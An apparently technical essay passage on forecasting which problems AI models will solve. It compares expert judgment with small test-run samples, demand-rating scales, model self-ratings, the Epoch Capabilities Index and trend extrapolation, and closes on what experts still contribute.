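Bramley, citing Benton, notes that results from fewer than ten test-takers can predict an item's difficulty better than experts can. On the GCSE mathematics papers, the judges usually predicted difficulty about as well as one pupil's marks did, and five pupils' marks were almost certain to predict it better. Larger trials are far more accurate. England's Standards and Testing Agency tries out its primary-school items on about a thousand pupils, and for the 2017 mathematics test, item difficulties in the trial correlated at about .98 with those in the real exam.

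A small sample of test results is not always more accurate than expert judgment. Bramley also simulated setting the pass mark from the results of 90 candidates per test. When the candidates were chosen at random, the pass mark was within one mark of the correct value 60% to 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for typical judges. But when the 90 came from only three schools, the typical error was slightly larger than the judges', presumably because pupils at the same school tend to make the same mistakes. Test runs of several AI models built on the same base could be misleading for the same reason.

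For a single model, it is easy to work out how much weight an expert deserves. If the model has a chance p of solving an item, the share of n runs that succeed has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true success rate p is 50%, the success rate observed over ten runs has a standard error of 0.158. Suppose an expert's estimates are unbiased, independent of the runs and typically off by 0.20. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, which are 0.025 for the runs and 0.040 for the expert. The expert therefore gets 0.025/(0.025 + 0.040), or 38% of the weight, and the combined estimate has an error of 0.124. If the model succeeds in seven of ten runs and the expert said 50%, the combined estimate is 62%.

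| Runs | Error of the runs alone | Weight on the expert | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 86% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 68% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 38% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 6% | 0.05 |

This expert's estimate is about as informative as six test runs. That calculation favors the expert because it assumes no bias. If the expert is 30 points too pessimistic about every item, combining the estimates with the test runs gives a typical error of 0.17, which is worse than using the runs alone.

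The cost of test runs depends on the problems and how the answers are graded. GPT-6 Astra attempted the ten problems in First Proof's third batch for $36, so ten attempts at each would cost about $360, but First Proof needed thirty experts to grade the answers. Lean checks proofs of Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures automatically, but each attempt costs up to $300, so ten attempts at each conjecture could cost $204,000.

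The larger limitation is that test runs measure a model that already exists. If today's model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 0.05% of the time, ten runs on each will probably produce no success on either, so they would not separate the two. Yet under the item response model, a successor whose ability is 3 units higher would solve the first 51% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Astra's repeated failures on Bloom's conjectures were similarly poor evidence about its successors. An expert who read the failed attempts might be able to tell a near miss from a hopeless one.

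### Predicting from a problem's features

If a model has already attempted many problems, a forecaster can look for features that its failures share. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate test items by how much they demand on 18 scales, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five branches of knowledge, how unusual the item is and how much material it contains. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved in her absence might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rates each item using written descriptions of the levels, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's.

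Each AI model then gets an ability level on each of the same scales, based on its results on 16,108 items. In a simplified example with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. For their actual predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models, using the demand ratings and a rating of how hard each item's answer is to guess.

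AUROC measures ranking accuracy as the chance that an item the model solved had a higher forecast than one it failed. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table compares the AUROC of the demand ratings, a predictor based on the words in each question, and a language model trained to make these forecasts.

| What was new to the predictor | Demand ratings | Words in the question | Trained language model |
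|---|---|---|---|
| Items only | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The forecasts based on demand ratings were also well calibrated, with an average gap between predicted and actual success rates of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. But the ranking got much worse for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the ranking score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops partly to a shortage of very hard items, which would matter even more for the models of late 2026 unless somebody has added harder items.

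Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) found much weaker results in *PredictaBoard*. They trained models called "assessors" to predict, from a question's text alone, whether another model would answer it correctly. The study covered 41 language models and 11,383 questions from one academic test. Most assessors were barely better than chance or slightly worse than chance, and a few came close to an AUROC of 0.7. The assessors did worse on a second test. The share of questions a user could safely give each model dropped sharply when the user would accept only 10% errors instead of 20%, and was close to zero for limits stricter than 5%.

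Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from their choice of items. Zhou and colleagues' word-based predictor used the same general kind of information as Pacchiardi and colleagues' assessors, yet it reached 0.81. Items from 63 tasks are easier to sort than questions from a single exam, just as human judges look more accurate when difficulty varies widely. The demand ratings helped mainly on new benchmarks, where the word-based predictor did no better than guessing.

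People may do no better than the weaker assessors. Pacchiardi and colleagues report that players of Carlini's game predicted GPT-4's answers only marginally better than random guessing. Those players weren't specialists in the subject of each question, so a physician predicting answers to medical questions might do better.

Some features that help predict whether AI will solve a problem exist only once somebody has solved it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts the success of AI coding agents from each task's description, the code that solves it and the tests that check that code. Including the solution and tests improves the predictions, but they are missing for open problems, as is the length of a known proof.

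None of these methods directly predicts how a model will perform before anyone has run it. A forecaster could guess the model's abilities and compare them with a problem's demands. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while models that reason at length before answering were stronger in logic and quantitative work. A forecaster who expects the next model to be larger, or to reason for longer, could raise the estimates of those abilities, but would still be guessing by how much.

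### Asking an AI how hard a problem is

An AI can rate a problem in seconds without any earlier results. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, had 38 language models rate graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 for difficulty without solving them, and compared the ratings with each model's own success on the 60 problems. The correlation was only −.185. (It is negative because problems rated harder should have lower success rates.)

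| Model's own rating | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 67% |
| Second quarter | 68% |
| Third quarter | 59% |
| Hardest quarter | 38% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but their ratings barely separated the rest by difficulty. A forecaster who knew the exact success rate for each quarter would improve the Brier score only from 0.24 to about 0.23. Adding an irrelevant passage to the problems cut accuracy by 12 percentage points, yet the models clearly didn't rate those versions as harder. They rated them slightly easier, by a margin small enough to be chance.

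Models aren't much better at comparing problems. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave models four exam questions at a time, with the answers, and asked them to rank the questions by how difficult they would find them. The models ordered roughly 60% to 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others. These scores are limited evidence of how well models predict which questions they will get right, because the researchers also counted a question as harder if the model's answer was longer. The larger models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly on average, so most pairs differed only in answer length.

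A model's ratings of its own attempt are more useful. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions from 38 tasks and had them rate their confidence, their ability and the effort each question took after answering. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best single rating had an average AUROC of 0.88 on tasks that mainly involve factual recall, but only 0.61 on causal reasoning.

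The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12, to rate how difficult each question would be for a typical language model and for a typical college graduate. On the standard tasks, the models' own ratings of effort, ability and confidence still added information for most models after the researchers accounted for Opus's ratings. This was less consistent on harder tasks. Effort added information for only six of the 12 models after the researchers accounted for difficulty for people. So an outside judge, even a strong AI, misses something about how a particular model will do. But the researchers used only one outside judge, and it rated difficulty for a "typical" model rather than for each of the 12.

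These self-ratings have little value for forecasting because the model makes them after answering, when somebody could grade the answer instead. Ratings made beforehand help some models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% of the hard questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline after considering its effort, ability and confidence, it was right on 42% of those it chose to answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved, from 52% to 53%. Averaging several models' ratings may not help much, because the 12 models ranked the tasks by effort in much the same order and so probably share many errors.

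### One scale for many models

Forecasters can also estimate difficulty from the scores of many AI models, without asking anyone to judge it. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and tests on one scale, using 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

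This is the item response model applied to whole tests instead of single items. A computer finds the values that best fit all known scores.

For example, suppose a is 1 for two tests. An old model scores 50% on the first and 12% on the second, so the second test is 2 units harder. A new model was run only on the second test and scored 88%. That puts it 2 units above that test's difficulty and 4 units above the old model, so it should score about 98% on the first test. Links like this let the index compare models released years apart, even though benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*.

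The index gives a score for a whole test but doesn't show which items a model will solve. Researchers can fit the same kind of formula to single items, but only if they have results for every item. *Beyond Scores* (2026) tested predictions for 41 models on mathematics questions that weren't in the method's training data. A standard item response model had an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, because it had no difficulty estimates for these questions. Predictions improved significantly with information about the skills each question requires.

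A single scale also assumes that a more capable model is more likely to succeed on every question. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by placing models and questions on a map, where the distance between a model and a question also affects the chance of success. Two models with the same overall score can then be strong on different groups of questions. The assumption fits even less well when people are added to the scale, since some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Using more abilities fits uneven strengths better but takes more data to estimate.

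### Extending the trend

A single ability scale is most useful for forecasting when forecasters track it over time. They fit a line to the best models' ability, extend it to the target date and convert the result back into a score. METR's time horizon works similarly, with hours of human work as the scale.

Extrapolating AI ability works better than extrapolating test scores. Suppose ability rises by 2 units a year. On a test with a steepness of 1, the best model scored 5% last year and 27% this year. A straight line through those scores gives 49% next year, but the formula gives 73%. The year after that, a straight line through 27% and 73% gives an impossible 119%, while the formula gives 95%.

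This method needs several scores that are comparable over time. Correcting FrontierMath's answer key made its earlier and later scores incomparable, and changing a model's budget or the software around it can do the same. A test also becomes uninformative near its maximum score. The difference between 98% and 99% is 0.7 units of ability at a steepness of 1, but only half an item on a 50-item test, so a few errors in the answer key would hide it.

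A new training method can change the pace of progress. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year. At the latest estimate of 3.6 months, it grows tenfold, so a forecaster who kept using the old rate would underestimate it by a factor of three. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, includes a method for detecting such accelerations. But Epoch AI notes that the paper focuses on accelerations with a single starting point, while real ones might be more gradual. Detection also requires results from after the change, and by then some forecasts will already be wrong.

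An expert who knows about a new training method could in principle adjust the trend forecast before the scores change. The adjustment can also make the forecast worse, as it did for the reviewer who overreacted to o3's jump on FrontierMath. It seems reasonable to start from the trend and ask experts to give a specific reason for departing from it and say how much it changes the forecast. "This test is hard for people" wouldn't count, because the past scores already reflect that.

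### What is left for experts

All of these methods start from a given set of problems, so somebody still has to judge whether those problems represent the work that matters. Demand ratings can help with this. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks also require abilities their designers didn't mean to measure, or cover too narrow a range of difficulty. But no rating of a virology question shows whether a novice could follow the answer at a laboratory bench. Someone who has done the work can say which steps the questions leave out, but that experience doesn't guarantee a good forecast of how many novices will succeed, as the virologists in the 2025 survey showed.

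Experts can also find faulty items, which statistical methods easily mistake for hard ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that a difficulty estimate based on results can also reflect whether the task is feasible and how strict the grading is. If an answer key is wrong, every good model fails the item and the formula puts it at the top of the difficulty scale. In Akimitsu's economics exam, the models got the hardest problem right only 0.3% of the time. A very hard problem or a sound one with the wrong key could produce that result, so someone has to work through the solution to find out which it is. The FrontierMath audit is a reason not to assume that such errors are rare. AI helped find errors in that audit and can do so elsewhere, but a person has to confirm what it flags.

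Shortcuts cause the opposite error. If a model guesses a pattern instead of proving it, the problem looks easy and the model looks more able than it is. If ability is measured on a single scale, this also raises the model's expected score on problems where guessing won't work. A specialist who reads the model's reasoning can notice the guess, as Epoch AI's fourteen mathematicians did with o3-mini.

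In some fields there are few or no results to use. Zhou and colleagues' scales don't cover robotics or tasks with images, and no test run can measure how often people will attempt a biological attack. Data on uplift exist but are expensive, because each run requires a human participant. With five novices in each group, as in the Los Alamos pilot, the difference between two success rates can have a standard error of 0.32. An unbiased expert with an error of 0.20 should get 71% of the weight when the two estimates are combined. In Active Site's trial of 153 people, where few in either group succeeded, the standard error was about 0.04, so the same expert should get about 3%.
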